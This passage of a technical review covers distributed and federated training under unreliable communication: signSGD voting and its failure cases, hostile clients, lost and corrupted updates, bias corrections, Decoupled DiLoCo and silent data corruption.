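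If the 40 hostile clients in the Gaussian example know the true sign and always vote against it, the vote fails about half the time instead of 4% of the time. At $S = 0.1$, an honest client is right only 54% of the time, and 8 such attackers among 100 clients are enough to make the wrong sign win more often than the right one. The paper's claim of robustness to nearly 50% hostile clients doesn't extend to the Byzantine attackers that Gupta and colleagues assume, who see all messages and work together.

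### The 2018 experiments

Bernstein and colleagues tested a variant called Signum, in which clients vote with the sign of their momentum, a running average of recent gradients. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet photographs, using 7 to 15 cloud machines with one graphics processor each. Training took about 25% less time than without compression, but test accuracy was slightly lower. Messages were 32 times smaller, but communication was only about four times faster, and computing gradients took as long as before. On a language model, each pass through the data was about three times faster than with the Adam optimizer, but the model learned less per pass, and the two methods were about level after two hours.

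In the test with hostile clients, some of seven machines inverted their signs. The classifier still learned with three of the seven hostile (43%), although the researchers had to lower the learning rate to keep training stable. They also tested Multi-Krum, a rule that discards outlying gradients. With seven machines, Multi-Krum can be set to tolerate at most two attackers, and it failed completely when there were more, while the vote degraded gradually. All the attackers in these tests were blind, which is the kind the proof covers.

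### When most gradients point the wrong way

A majority vote ignores the size of gradients, so its sign can differ from that of the average gradient. *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a client's gradient is 4 with probability 1/4 and −1 with probability 3/4. The mean is 1 − 3/4 = 1/4, so the parameter should go down. The expected sign is 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2, so signSGD usually moves the parameter up, and the loss rises on average at any fixed step size.

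Adding clients makes this worse. With 11 clients drawing from this distribution, the majority is wrong 97% of the time. For voting to reduce noise, each client must be wrong less than half the time (*Sign Operator for Coping with Heavy-Tailed Noise in Non-Convex Optimization*, 2025).

The example breaks the symmetry assumption. Bernstein and colleagues had already published a similar one, with values of 50 and −1. They argued that real gradients average over a batch, which makes their noise nearly symmetric. The distributions they measured for three weights of an image classifier supported this. Batches also help in Karimireddy and colleagues' example, where a client that averages 100 draws before taking the sign gets a positive sign about 85% of the time.

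Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Better Convergence Guarantees for Sign-Based Momentum Methods* that momentum can have the same effect by averaging gradients over rounds. They proved that Signum on a single machine converges at the usual rate of $1/T^{1/4}$ with small batches and without assuming symmetric noise.

However, averaging doesn't always fix signSGD, which can fail even with exact gradients. Karimireddy and colleagues also constructed a two-parameter loss, $\epsilon|x_1+x_2| + |x_1-x_2|$ with $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, whose minimum is at (0, 0). Starting from (1, 1), the gradient's two coordinates always have opposite signs, so signSGD raises one parameter and lowers the other by the same amount. Their sum stays at 2 for any choice of step size, so signSGD never reaches the minimum.

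### Clients with different data

Heterogeneity causes the 4 and −1 problem even without noise. Suppose four clients have exact gradients of 4, −1, −1 and −1 for some parameter. The average is positive, but the vote is three to one for negative. Larger batches and momentum don't help, because each client's gradient is already exact. The failure bound doesn't apply either, because it defines $S$ relative to one true gradient that all honest clients estimate. Gupta and colleagues accordingly list identical, single-peaked distributions of honest gradients among the method's requirements.

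One fix is to make the signs random, a form of stochastic rounding. In *Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2020) and later work, a client with value $v$ sends +1 with probability $(R+v)/(2R)$ and −1 otherwise, where $R$ is at least as large as any possible $|v|$. The expected vote is $v/R$, so larger gradients count for more on average, although each client still sends one bit per coordinate.

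With $R = 4$, the first client in the example always sends +1, and each of the others sends +1 with probability 3/8. If ties are broken at random, the vote is positive, and therefore correct, about 54% of the time. That accuracy rises with the number of clients, reaching about 95% with 500 clients in the same proportions. *Communication Efficient Federated Learning with Energy Awareness over Wireless Networks* (2020) relies on the same effect, since its convergence argument needs the vote to be correct more than half the time.

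Jiang, Yu and colleagues proved that with $n$ clients, $d$ parameters and $T$ rounds, the gradient under this scheme shrinks to the order of $\sqrt{d/T} + d/\sqrt{n}$. Longer training doesn't reduce the second term. They removed it by making the server's reply random as well. If 60% of the votes for a coordinate are positive, the server returns +1 with probability 0.6. The reply then equals the average vote in expectation, and the bound becomes $(d/T)^{1/4}$, which goes to zero as $T$ grows. When they trained ResNet-50 on eight machines, this version reached the highest accuracy of the five sign methods they compared.

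Random signs can give hostile clients more influence than honest ones. In the example, an honest client with a gradient of −1 contributes −1/4 to the expected vote. An attacker still has only one vote per coordinate, but it can send −1 every time and contribute four times as much.

Error feedback is another repair, but it requires each client to send a scale along with its signs. Smirnova and Kravatskiy (2026) point out in *Sign compression for Muon* that the server then has to average the messages instead of counting votes. The server's reply is no longer one bit per coordinate unless the server compresses it separately. A hostile client could also remove the limit on its influence by reporting a huge scale.

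*SignSGD with Federated Voting* (Park, Poor and Lee, 2024) replaces the majority vote with a weighted one. The server learns a weight for each client because clients with small batches send less reliable signs. This corrects for unequal noise, which is a different problem from clients' data favoring different update directions.

### Votes in newer optimizers

A later method, SignMuon, combines sign voting with Muon, an optimizer that treats each layer's weights as a matrix. Muon adjusts the momentum matrix so that the update is equally strong in all the directions the matrix contains. Each SignMuon client makes this adjustment and then votes with the signs of the result.

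Smirnova and Kravatskiy tested signSGD and SignMuon on CIFAR-10 with 11 clients that had the same mix of images. SignSGD reached 81.4% accuracy, close to the 81.7% of uncompressed gradient descent. SignMuon reached 85.7%, close to the 86.0% of uncompressed Muon. They also found a 4 × 4 gradient for which SignMuon increases the loss at every step, but they did not observe this on random test problems, so it may be rare in practice. The variants they proved to converge, which apply error feedback to the gradient, reached about 84%.

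In *SignMuon*, Mishra, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with up to 1.56 billion parameters on eight GPUs. In 30-minute runs, SignMuon had the lowest loss of four sign-based methods for all nine combinations of model and dataset. Their convergence proof assumes that the vote agrees well enough with the true gradient, which rules out cases like the 4 × 4 one.

They also showed that one-bit votes can lose their advantage when there is no central server. Every machine then needs every other machine's vote, so traffic per machine grows with the number of machines. Standard software for uncompressed averaging avoids this growth by adding up the numbers along the way. By their formulas, one-bit votes cut traffic by a factor of 8 with 8 machines and a factor of 4 with 16, but don't reduce it with 64.

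### Votes that add up in transit

Wireless systems in which all clients transmit at once avoid this growth. *OptiVote* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for satellites that train a model together over laser links. Each coordinate gets two adjacent time slots. A satellite sends a light pulse in the first slot to vote +1 and in the second to vote −1. The receiving satellite compares the total energy in the two slots and takes the slot with more energy as the majority vote. A vote takes the same time with four satellites as with a hundred. Earlier schemes that add radio or light waves need precisely aligned phases, which are hard to maintain between moving satellites. Adding energies does not require this alignment.

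However, the votes no longer count equally. Received power falls with the square of distance, so at equal transmission power a satellite 500 km away outweighs one 2,000 km away by a factor of 16. Any client that transmits with more power also gets a larger vote, and the receiver can't detect this because it never receives the votes individually.

OptiVote adjusts each satellite's power after every round. A satellite that agreed with the last majority on more coordinates than average raises its power, and the others lower theirs. This rewards agreement, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as weighting by importance. A satellite with unusual data would tend to lose influence even if its data were correct.

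The simulation had 100 satellites, four of which took part in each round, learning to classify handwritten digits. OptiVote's loss settled at about 0.15 with evenly mixed data and at 0.35 to 0.45 with uneven data, the lowest of the five methods in both cases. Federated averaging over the same links stayed near 2, little better than guessing. Federated averaging normally learns this task easily, so its poor result here reflects the distortion of its analogue signals. The comparison is not evidence that votes work better than averages over a reliable link.

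For the theory, let $q$ be the chance that one satellite votes for the wrong sign and $\xi$ the ratio of the energy received from one satellite to the noise in the receiver. The chance that the receiver decides on the wrong sign is at most

$$\frac{Mq + 1/\xi}{M + 2/\xi}$$

With $q = 0.2$ and $\xi = 1$, the bound is 0.30 for 4 satellites and 0.21 for 100. It approaches 1/2 when noise is much stronger than the signal. Without noise it equals $q$, so it is no better for 100 voters than for one, although a true majority of 100 such voters would almost never be wrong. The bound is this loose because Zhang and colleagues assumed very strong random fluctuations in the received energy, to keep the formula simple and the estimate cautious.

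These errors enter the convergence bound through the expected progress in a round. A wrong decision on a coordinate moves the parameter the wrong way, which costs twice the progress that a correct decision would have brought. Receiver noise therefore reduces progress to a fraction $M/(M+2/\xi)$ of what it would otherwise be. The bound on the average gradient after $N$ rounds is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\left(\delta\sqrt{\|L\|_1}\Big(F(w^{(0)}) - F^* + \frac{\gamma}{2}\Big) + \frac{2\sqrt{2}}{3}\sqrt{\gamma}\,\|\sigma\|_1\right), \qquad \delta = \frac{1 + 2/(\xi M)}{\sqrt{\gamma}}$$

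Here $F(w^{(0)}) - F^*$ is the distance from the starting loss to the lowest possible loss, $\|L\|_1$ measures how quickly the gradient can change, $\|\sigma\|_1$ is the total noise from sampling data, and $\gamma$ sets the batch size, $N/\gamma$. Receiver noise appears only in $\delta$. With four satellites, this noise multiplies the first term by 1.5 at $\xi = 1$ and by 6 at $\xi = 0.1$. With 100 satellites, the factor at $\xi = 0.1$ is only 1.2. The bound still falls to zero as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so random errors in the received vote slow training without changing where it ends up. The proof assumes that every satellite has the same average received power and that every gradient is an unbiased estimate of the global one, so the bound doesn't account for near satellites outvoting distant ones or for differences between satellites' data.

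## Updates that never arrive

Most federated systems send each update as a separate message, and sometimes the message is lost. Communication engineers model this as an erasure channel. Each message disappears with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise arrives intact, and the receiver can detect the loss. The model suits low-power sensors, which send short messages over weak radio links and can't repeat them many times.

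In 2022, researchers applied this model to federated averaging and compared two ways of handling a missing client. The server can discard the client for that round and average whatever arrives, as FedAvg does. Or it can reuse the last model the client delivered:

$$x^{(t)} = \frac{1}{D}\Big(\sum_{i \in S} D_i\, x_i^{(t)} + \sum_{j \in F} D_j\, x_j^{(t-1)}\Big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of clients whose updates arrived, $F$ is the set whose updates did not, $D_i$ is the number of examples client $i$ holds, and $D$ is the total over all clients.

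### Discarding the client or reusing its last model

Whether the server discards missing clients or reuses their old models matters most when clients have different data. Suppose two clients train a model with one parameter, and each reaches its own optimum, which is 0 for one and 10 for the other. If the server discards missing clients, the shared model is 5 when both models arrive but 0 or 10 when only one does, so it keeps jumping between these values. If the server reuses old models, the average includes both clients in every round and stays at 5.

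The simulations showed the same pattern. With three devices that held different data, the error kept fluctuating when the server left out missing devices. With reuse, the error fell to the level of training with no lost messages, even when half of all messages were lost. Progress in the early rounds was slower, though. In another test, four clients each held 700 images of a single handwritten digit. Reuse again matched training with no lost messages, while leaving out missing clients made the accuracy swing from round to round.

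With evenly mixed data the result reversed, and discarding converged faster than reusing a client's old model. Clients' models are then good substitutes for each other, so a missing one has little effect, whereas an old one pulls the average back toward its earlier value. If all clients would send the same model, reuse undoes on average a share $\epsilon$ of the change since their previous model.

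The researchers proved that reuse converges to the same optimum as loss-free training. After $t$ rounds, the average squared distance from the optimum is at most

$$\frac{F(x^{(0)}) - F(x^*)}{t\,\beta^2}, \qquad \beta^2 = \frac{\mu^2}{2L} - 2L\epsilon^2$$

where $F$ is the loss, $x^*$ its minimum, and $L$ and $\mu$ are upper and lower limits on how fast the gradient changes. The bound is useful only if $\beta^2$ is positive, which requires $\epsilon < \mu/(2L)$. In the best case, when $L = \mu$, the channel may lose just under half of all messages. When $L$ is 100 times $\mu$, which is common, it may lose fewer than 0.5%. The simulations with 50% loss therefore lie outside the theorem.

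The proof also assumes convex losses, equal amounts of data, the same $\epsilon$ for every client, and one full gradient step per round. It also assumes that the server always has a missing client's model from the previous round. But at $\epsilon = 0.1$, a tenth of the missing clients were also missing in the previous round, and at $\epsilon = 0.5$, half were.

### When some clients get through more often

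If all clients lose messages equally often, the losses only add noise. In the example with targets 0 and 10, if each client now sends a small step toward its target and each message arrives with probability 0.5, the model fluctuates around 5. Its standard deviation is about 0.9 at a learning rate of 0.1 and about 0.3 at 0.01, so a low enough learning rate makes the noise negligible.

Unequal losses change what the model learns. Suppose the client that wants 0 delivers with probability 0.9 and the one that wants 10 with probability 0.5:

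| What arrives | Probability | Average target |
|---|---|---|
| Both updates | 0.45 | 5 |
| Only the first | 0.45 | 0 |
| Only the second | 0.05 | 10 |
| Neither | 0.05 | the model does not move |

The average target over the rounds in which at least one update arrives is (0.45 × 5 + 0.05 × 10)/0.95, or about 2.9. A lower learning rate only brings the model closer to 2.9. In effect, the server weights the first client at 71% and the second at 29%, although both should have 50%.

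*Empowering Federated Learning with Implicit Gossiping* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2024) proves that this bias arises in federated averaging whenever delivery probabilities differ, even with exact gradients and a simple quadratic loss. In its example, two clients have targets of 0 and 100, and the first delivers its update half the time. If the second delivers with probability $p$, the model settles on average at $150p/(1+p)$, which is 50 when $p = 0.5$ but about 14 when $p = 0.1$.

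The server can correct the bias if it knows the probabilities. It divides each arriving update by that client's delivery probability $p_i$, adds up the results, and divides by the number of all $n$ clients, not just those that got through:

$$x^{(t+1)} = x^{(t)} + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{\Delta_i}{p_i}$$

In the example, the second client's update arrives half the time, so it counts double when it does. The first client's update counts 1.11 times. The expected step then points toward 5.

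Random-k sparsification makes the same correction when it multiplies the coordinates it keeps by $d/k$. An update that arrives with probability $p$ and is weighted by $1/p$ has a variance of $1/p - 1$ times its squared norm, which has the same form as random-k's $\omega = d/k - 1$. A client using random-k chooses $k$, but the server has to estimate how often a phone's updates will arrive.

The variance of the corrected step depends on the least reliable client. With the model at 5 and delivery probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the variance is 6.9, slightly below the 8.5 of plain averaging. If the second client delivers 5% of the time, its update is multiplied by 20 when it arrives, and the variance rises to 119. Plain averaging would then have a variance of 3.4, but its model would settle near 0.3.

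### Correcting the bias without knowing the probabilities

In *Fast Federated Learning in the Presence of Arbitrary Device Unavailability*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) object that inverse weighting works only if each client's chance of responding is known and stays the same from round to round. Their method, MIFA, stores every client's latest update and averages all of them in every round, using old ones for absent clients, so every client has the same weight however often it responds. MIFA reuses only the client's update, whereas the 2022 rule reuses its whole model, which pulls the shared model back toward an old position.

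MIFA's proof holds for any pattern of absences, even one an adversary chooses. For strongly convex losses, the main error term is proportional to $\bar\tau + 1$, where $\bar\tau$ is the average age of the stored updates in rounds. If each message arrives independently with probability $p$, then $\bar\tau + 1$ approaches $1/p$, so the slowdown from unreliable clients again grows with $1/p$. Gu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid it.

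The proof requires every client to respond in the first round, so that the server has an update from each one to reuse. After that, absences may grow longer, but only slowly, as training goes on. Xiang and colleagues point out that for non-convex loss functions, the proof needs a fixed limit on the length of an absence, and that there is no such limit when updates are lost at random, because a client can always miss another round.

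MIFA also needs a lot of memory. For twenty organisations training a 7-billion-parameter model, the server would have to store 560 GB of updates. Gu and colleagues suggest that each client keep its own last update and send only the difference from it, which leaves the server with a single running average. The clients then need the storage instead, and *Overcoming Challenges of Partial Client Participation in Federated Learning* (2025) notes that small devices may lack the space. Each client must also find out whether its last message arrived, or its record and the server's will no longer match. The method can't help with phones that take part only once.

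Methods also differ in how much weight they give an old update. MIFA gives it full weight, while *FedAR* (2024) sets the weight according to how many rounds the client has been absent.

Xiang and colleagues' method, FedPBC, avoids stored updates. All clients train in every round, whether or not their messages get through. The server averages the models that arrive and returns the average only to the clients that sent them. The others continue from their own models. When a client reconnects after being cut off for ten rounds, the model it sends therefore includes the training it did during those rounds.

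This removes the bias because averaging among the connected clients doesn't change the mean over all clients. In the example with targets 0 and 10, that mean moves toward 5 in every round, whichever messages are lost. The server's copy stays close to that mean as long as the learning rate is small enough to keep the clients' models similar. FedPBC handles broken connections well, but it doesn't help when a phone is switched off, because the phone does no training that it could send later.

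Feng, Arafa and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding Federated Learning over Unreliable Networks*, analysed a server that reuses old gradients and can receive updates from only a limited number of clients per round. Picking the clients with the oldest updates, or adding bandwidth, sped up training when connections were reliable but not when they were erratic. This is because, if 100 clients share 20 channels and each has a 10% chance of a working link, about ten are reachable, so the server takes all of them whichever scheduling rule it uses. Momentum on the server still helped when connections were erratic.

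### Selecting clients to offset failures

A server can also ask unreliable clients more often. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning in Unreliable Wireless Networks*, worked out which clients it should favour. Their bound on the average squared gradient norm has several terms that shrink as training continues and one that does not. Apart from a constant factor of about 15, the lasting term is

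$$\chi^2(\bar\beta\,\|\,p)\,V^2 + \chi^2(\bar\alpha\,\|\,\alpha)\,G^2, \qquad \chi^2(a\,\|\,b) = \sum_j \frac{(a_j - b_j)^2}{b_j}$$

The first part compares each client's actual share in the average, $\bar\beta$, with its proper share, here $p$. For the shares of 71% and 29% above, the divergence is 0.18. The second part does the same for labels, comparing the mix that reaches the model, $\bar\alpha$, with the mix in the whole dataset, $\alpha$. $V^2$ measures how much clients' gradients differ within one class, and $G^2$ is an upper bound on the squared size of the gradient.

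Wang and colleagues found that $G^2$ was hundreds to thousands of times larger than $V^2$ on two image datasets, so the mix of labels matters far more than which client supplies them. Their method, FedCote, chooses selection probabilities that bring $\bar\alpha$ as close as possible to $\alpha$. If one of two clients with pictures of cats is unreachable, the server can select the other more often. The server needs every client's failure probability and label proportions to do this. Wang and colleagues consider the proportions hardly sensitive, which may be true for photographs but less so for a hospital's diagnoses.

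In the experiments, the server selected 10 of 20 clients per round. Twelve clients never failed, two failed half the time, two failed 80% of the time, and four always failed. In the uneven split, each client held two of ten classes, and only the eight unreliable clients held the last four classes. This is a severe test because the lost updates all come from certain kinds of data. The table gives test accuracy on data with equal amounts per client, averaged over five runs.

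| Method | Digits, even | Digits, uneven | CIFAR-10, even | CIFAR-10, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg without failures | 96.0% | 91.3% | 86.2% | 77.0% |
| FedAvg | 95.9% | 84.1% | 84.5% | 68.6% |
| FedCote | 95.9% | 91.5% | 84.6% | 75.2% |
| Inverse weighting | 92.9% | 86.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Client failures lowered FedAvg's accuracy by at most two points when data was evenly mixed across clients, but by seven to eight when it was uneven. FedCote recovered all of this loss on the digits and most of it on CIFAR-10, where results varied by several points between runs. It could do so because every class still had at least two clients whose updates sometimes arrived, and no selection rule can recover a class held only by clients that always fail.

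Inverse weighting did no better than guessing on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues blame the division by small delivery probabilities, but the version they tested also weights whole models, whereas the correction above weights updates. The weights given to the models that arrive rarely add up to one, so each round scales the shared model's parameters up or down. If the weights add up to 0.7, every parameter shrinks by 30% even when all clients send identical models. Weighting updates avoids this, so the failure is weak evidence against inverse weighting in general.

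### Decoupled DiLoCo

Missing updates are also a problem in data centres. In standard data-parallel training, each group of chips computes a gradient on part of the data and must average it with the others at every step, so one broken chip can stop them all. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's system for continuing training without the missing machines. The system builds on DiLoCo, which applies the local steps of federated averaging to language models.

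The chips form several groups called learners, each with a complete copy of the model and its own portion of the training data. A separate program, the syncer, plays the part of the server:

1. Each learner trains at its own pace and never waits for the others.
2. The syncer divides the model into 24 fragments and synchronises one per step, so each fragment has its turn every 24 steps.
3. For each fragment, the syncer waits until a minimum number of learners have reported, usually just one. It then waits a little longer, a period called the grace window, if this won't delay training.
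4. It combines the updates that have arrived, applies momentum, and sends the new fragment to the learners, which overwrite their own copies.

A learner that returns after a short interruption continues with its slightly outdated model and receives the new fragments in turn. After a long one, it copies the model and the optimizer's state from a healthy learner.

The syncer weights each update by the number of tokens (pieces of text) the learner has processed, multiplied by its tokens per step. A learner that completes half the usual steps gets half the weight, and one that completes all its steps with half its chips gets a quarter. For most of the model, the syncer also averages the lengths and directions of the updates separately. The learners' updates are almost at right angles to one another, so a plain average of eight is about 35% as long as a single update, while an average of four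 is about 50% as long. Averaging the lengths separately keeps the size of the combined update steady when learners drop out.

The researchers simulated failures on far more chips than they used, assuming that each chip fails once a year on average. The table shows goodput, the share of the available computing time spent on useful training steps. Elastic training is a version of data-parallel training that can continue on fewer chips after a pause to reorganise.

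| | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time between failures | 3.5 minutes | 26 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Data-parallel | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Data-parallel, elastic | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled, 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled, 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

To measure how failures affected the model, researchers replayed the simulated events while training a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. Data-parallel training without failures averaged 70.1% on text benchmarks and 58.7% on vision benchmarks. The decoupled system, with eight learners and the failure rate of 1.2 million chips, averaged 69.8% and 58.6%. After further training to follow instructions, the decoupled model scored lower than the data-parallel model on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge (18.3% against 21.4%), but higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics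 problems (28.7% against 23.8%). The decoupled model trained without failures also scored about three points lower than the data-parallel model on MMLU-Pro, so the failures probably did not cause that drop.

In a test with eight learners on two types of chip, a 2-billion-parameter model scored 37.6% on vision benchmarks when the syncer waited for all eight learners, but 25.7% when it proceeded as soon as one had reported. Adding a grace window, in which the syncer waited briefly for more learners, raised the score to 37.0% without leaving any chips idle.

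Moderate compression also did little harm when combined with failures. In a run with simulated failures, rounding the updates from 16 bits per number to 4 raised the loss on held-out data by only 0.09%, but rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32%, and to 1 bit by 83%.

Douillard and colleagues let the syncer ignore missing learners, the same rule that failed in the 2022 simulations with uneven data. It does little harm here because all learners draw on the same mixture of text and images, so they can replace one another. If the clients were hospitals or phones, whose data differ, the syncer would favour those with the fastest and most reliable machines, because it ignores absent clients and gives slow ones less weight.

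### Repairing losses in transit

Instead of tolerating lost updates, a system can make sure they arrive. Networks lose individual packets rather than whole updates, and a packet usually carries at most about 1,500 bytes. The 6.7 MB update of the small digit classifier therefore needs about 4,500 packets. If the network loses one packet in a thousand, an update has only about a 1% chance of arriving complete unless the system recovers the missing packets.

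TCP, the internet's usual transport protocol, resends lost packets, which is slow when losses are frequent. Forward error correction sends redundant packets in advance so the receiver can reconstruct missing ones. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *On model transmission strategies in federated learning with lossy communications*, combined both methods with compression in a system called FedLC, because compression frees up bits for the redundant packets. At packet losses of 10 to 50%, FedLC raised accuracy by 3.9% on average within a fixed training time, or cut traffic by 34 to 48%, compared with earlier methods.

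Fountain codes take redundancy further by letting the sender produce an endless stream of different packets from one update. The receiver can rebuild the update from almost any set of these packets, provided it has slightly more than the original number, so it only has to tell the sender when to stop. *Efficient Distributed Learning Over Lossy Wireless Networks* (Paolini, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with TCP for a small digit classifier. Clients sent about 12% fewer packets than with TCP at 10% packet loss, and about 84% fewer at 90% loss. But decoding took so long that communication rounds lasted about 157% longer at 10% loss and 16 to 19% longer at 90% loss.

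## Updates that arrive damaged by bit errors or faulty hardware

A damaged update is harder for the server to detect than a missing one because it can look like any other list of numbers. How much harm it does depends on which bits are wrong. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits for its order of magnitude, and 23 fraction bits for its exact value within that order. The table shows how flipping a single bit changes the number 0.5.

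| Flipped bit | Result |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Only the last of these does serious damage. The highest exponent bit is 0 in every number between −2 and 2, a range that covers nearly every coordinate of an update, so flipping it almost always produces a huge number. Averaging does not fix this, because a value of 1.7 × 10³⁸ from one of 100 clients still leaves an average of 1.7 × 10³⁶. If a link flips one bit in 10,000, the highest exponent bit flips in about 166 of the 1.66 million numbers in an update for the small digit classifier.

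Compressing an update by quantizing it to a fixed range also limits the damage that bit errors can do. If a client sends each number as one of 256 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1, no pattern of flipped bits can produce a value outside that range. A single flipped bit changes a number by at most about half the range, which would turn 0.5 into about −0.5, and by as little as 0.008.

This protection depends on choosing the range in advance. Many quantizers instead set the range from the largest coordinate of the update. If that coordinate has been corrupted to 10³⁸ before quantization, the grid becomes so coarse that all the undamaged coordinates round to the same value. Top-k doesn't help either, because it keeps the largest coordinates and so always sends the corrupted one.

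### Errors on the way up and on the way down

Correcting every bit error on a wireless link uses transmission power and decoding time. In *How Robust is Federated Learning to Communication Error?*, Qu, Song and colleagues (2023) studied how many errors a system could leave uncorrected and found that the uplink, from clients to server, tolerates far more errors than the downlink.

Bit errors do less harm on the uplink than on the downlink for two reasons. First, random errors hit different coordinates in different clients' updates, and the server's averaging divides each error by the number of clients. On the downlink, averaging doesn't help in the same way because, in the analysis, all clients receive the same damaged copy of the model and train on it. Second, clients upload updates but download the whole model, whose parameters spread over a wider range, so the same flipped bit causes a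 larger error.

Both effects can be put into numbers. If each bit flips with probability $b$ and the range has width $\rho$, the highest bit moves a number by $\rho/2$, the next by $\rho/4$, and so on. The expected squared error per coordinate is then about $b\rho^2(1/4 + 1/16 + \dots) = b\rho^2/3$. Averaging over $n$ clients divides this by $n$. Qu and colleagues put these errors into a convergence bound and worked out which error rates would do equal harm in the two directions:

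$$b_{\text{down}} = \frac{b_{\text{up}}}{2n}\left(\frac{\rho_{\text{update}}}{\rho_{\text{model}}}\right)^2$$

They tested the formula with five clients that trained small classifiers on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. The model's range was about ten times that of the updates, so the formula predicted that the downlink would tolerate 1/1000 of the uplink's error rate. Training tolerated one wrong bit in 10,000 on the downlink and one in 10 on the uplink. When clients uploaded whole models instead of updates, the two ranges were nearly equal and the predicted ratio was 1/10. The uplink then tolerated only one wrong bit in 1,000. All the reported rates are powers of ten, so the experiments confirm the formula only to within an order of magnitude. In another test with one bit in 10 wrong, increasing the number of clients from one to eight improved training when the errors were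 on the uplink but not when they were on the downlink.

The result holds only for numbers with a fixed range. An error rate of one in 10 would destroy an update made of ordinary 32-bit numbers, as the arithmetic above shows. The data were also evenly mixed across clients, which makes their updates similar and each one less important.

The proof also wrongly treats bit errors as unbiased. In ordinary binary codes, random flips pull every number toward the middle of the range. If the range is −1 to 1 and one bit in 10 flips, a value of 0.5 arrives as 0.4 on average, and adding clients doesn't remove this bias. It does little harm to updates centred on zero, because shrinking every coordinate by 20% has the same effect as lowering the learning rate by 20%.

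### Noise in the broadcast model

A lower learning rate also reduces the damage from uplink errors, because it makes the updates smaller and narrows their range. It doesn't narrow the range of the model that the server sends out. Qin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rateless Coding for Efficient Model Broadcast in Federated Learning*, analysed this case. In their setup the server keeps an exact copy of the model, and client $i$ receives it in round $t$ with an error $\delta_i^{(t)}$. After $T$ rounds with $H$ local steps each, the average squared gradient norm is at most

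$$\frac{4\,(F(x^{(0)})-F^*)}{\eta TH} + \frac{8L^2}{T}\sum_{t}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathbb{E}\|\delta_i^{(t)}\|^2 + 8\eta^2L^2H^2(3\sigma_G^2+\sigma_L^2) + \frac{2L\eta\sigma_L^2}{n}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L$ limits how fast the gradient changes, $\sigma_G^2$ measures heterogeneity and $\sigma_L^2$ the noise from sampling data. Long training with a low learning rate shrinks every term except the second, which does not contain $\eta$. Each round adds its own squared error to the sum. If the errors stay the same size, the sum grows as fast as $T$ and the term never falls. A client that starts from the wrong point measures its gradient at the wrong point, however small its steps are.

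This upper bound covers even errors that always push in the same direction. Unbiased errors can do less harm. On a quadratic loss, for example, the gradients at randomly displaced points average out to the correct gradient, so small steps would remove most of the noise. A low learning rate can therefore help in some cases, although the bound shows that it gives no general guarantee.

Qin and colleagues conclude that the broadcast must become more accurate as training goes on, and they let the permitted squared error fall roughly as $1/t$. Wei and Shen (2021), in *Federated Learning over Noisy Channels*, had found a stricter condition for systems that transmit whole models. To keep the usual $1/T$ convergence rate, the ratio of signal power to noise power must grow as $t^2$. If the system transmits only the change since the last round, a constant ratio is enough, because the changes get smaller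 as training settles and the noise shrinks with them. *Improved Convergence Analysis and SNR Control Strategies for Federated Learning* (2023) also found downlink noise more harmful than uplink noise, without assuming any limit on the differences between clients.

To save bandwidth, Qin and colleagues protect the bits of each parameter unequally. The server rounds the parameters to a limited number of bits, protects all but the lowest bit so that at most one in 10,000 is wrong, and tolerates more errors in the lowest bit, where a flip changes the parameter by only one rounding step. It sends the bits with a fountain code. Clients need fewer packets than usual to decode the message because the model each has just trained is a good guess at the new one. In simulations with three clients and evenly mixed CIFAR-10 images, the broadcast took a total of 67 transmitted symbols per parameter, compared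 with 250 for a conventional error-correcting code with retransmission, at about the same accuracy of 78%. The simulations lasted only ten rounds, too few to test the long-term effect of the bit errors.

*Federated learning over physical channels* (Zhang and Mou, 2025) instead makes the noise unbiased in both directions between clients and server. Rounding a noisy signal to the nearest permitted level gives the wrong value on average, especially near the ends of the scale. The receiver corrects this by replacing the rounded value with a randomly chosen level, using probabilities that make the average correct. Clients update their own copies of the model with the noisy gradients they receive, so the copies slowly diverge. The server occasionally sends the exact model over an error-protected channel to make the copies identical again.

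### Silent data corruption

Error correction can remove errors on a link if the designers accept the overhead. Neither it nor a checksum helps when the client's processor miscalculates the update before sending it. Engineers call this silent data corruption when the hardware does not report the error. Most of the evidence comes from training language models in data centres. Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models, and Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3.

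Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each with a healthy machine, had both run exactly the same training, and took any difference between the two as corruption. They looked at three levels:

- **Parts of a layer.** After each attention or feed-forward computation, they overwrote the faulty machine's result with the correct one, so that errors couldn't build up. Twelve of the 15 machines made errors in this test, usually in bursts. On the worst machine, 2.9% of the values in the attention computation were wrong on average. Some errors were enormous, but most machines got only a tiny fraction of values wrong.
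- **One training step.** They let errors build up within a step and then reset the parameters. The error in the gradient was never longer than 5.1% of the gradient itself.
- **A whole training run.** Without any resets, the loss was almost identical to that of the healthy machine, while the parameters drifted steadily away. One machine made no errors for 450 steps and then drifted about as fast as the others.

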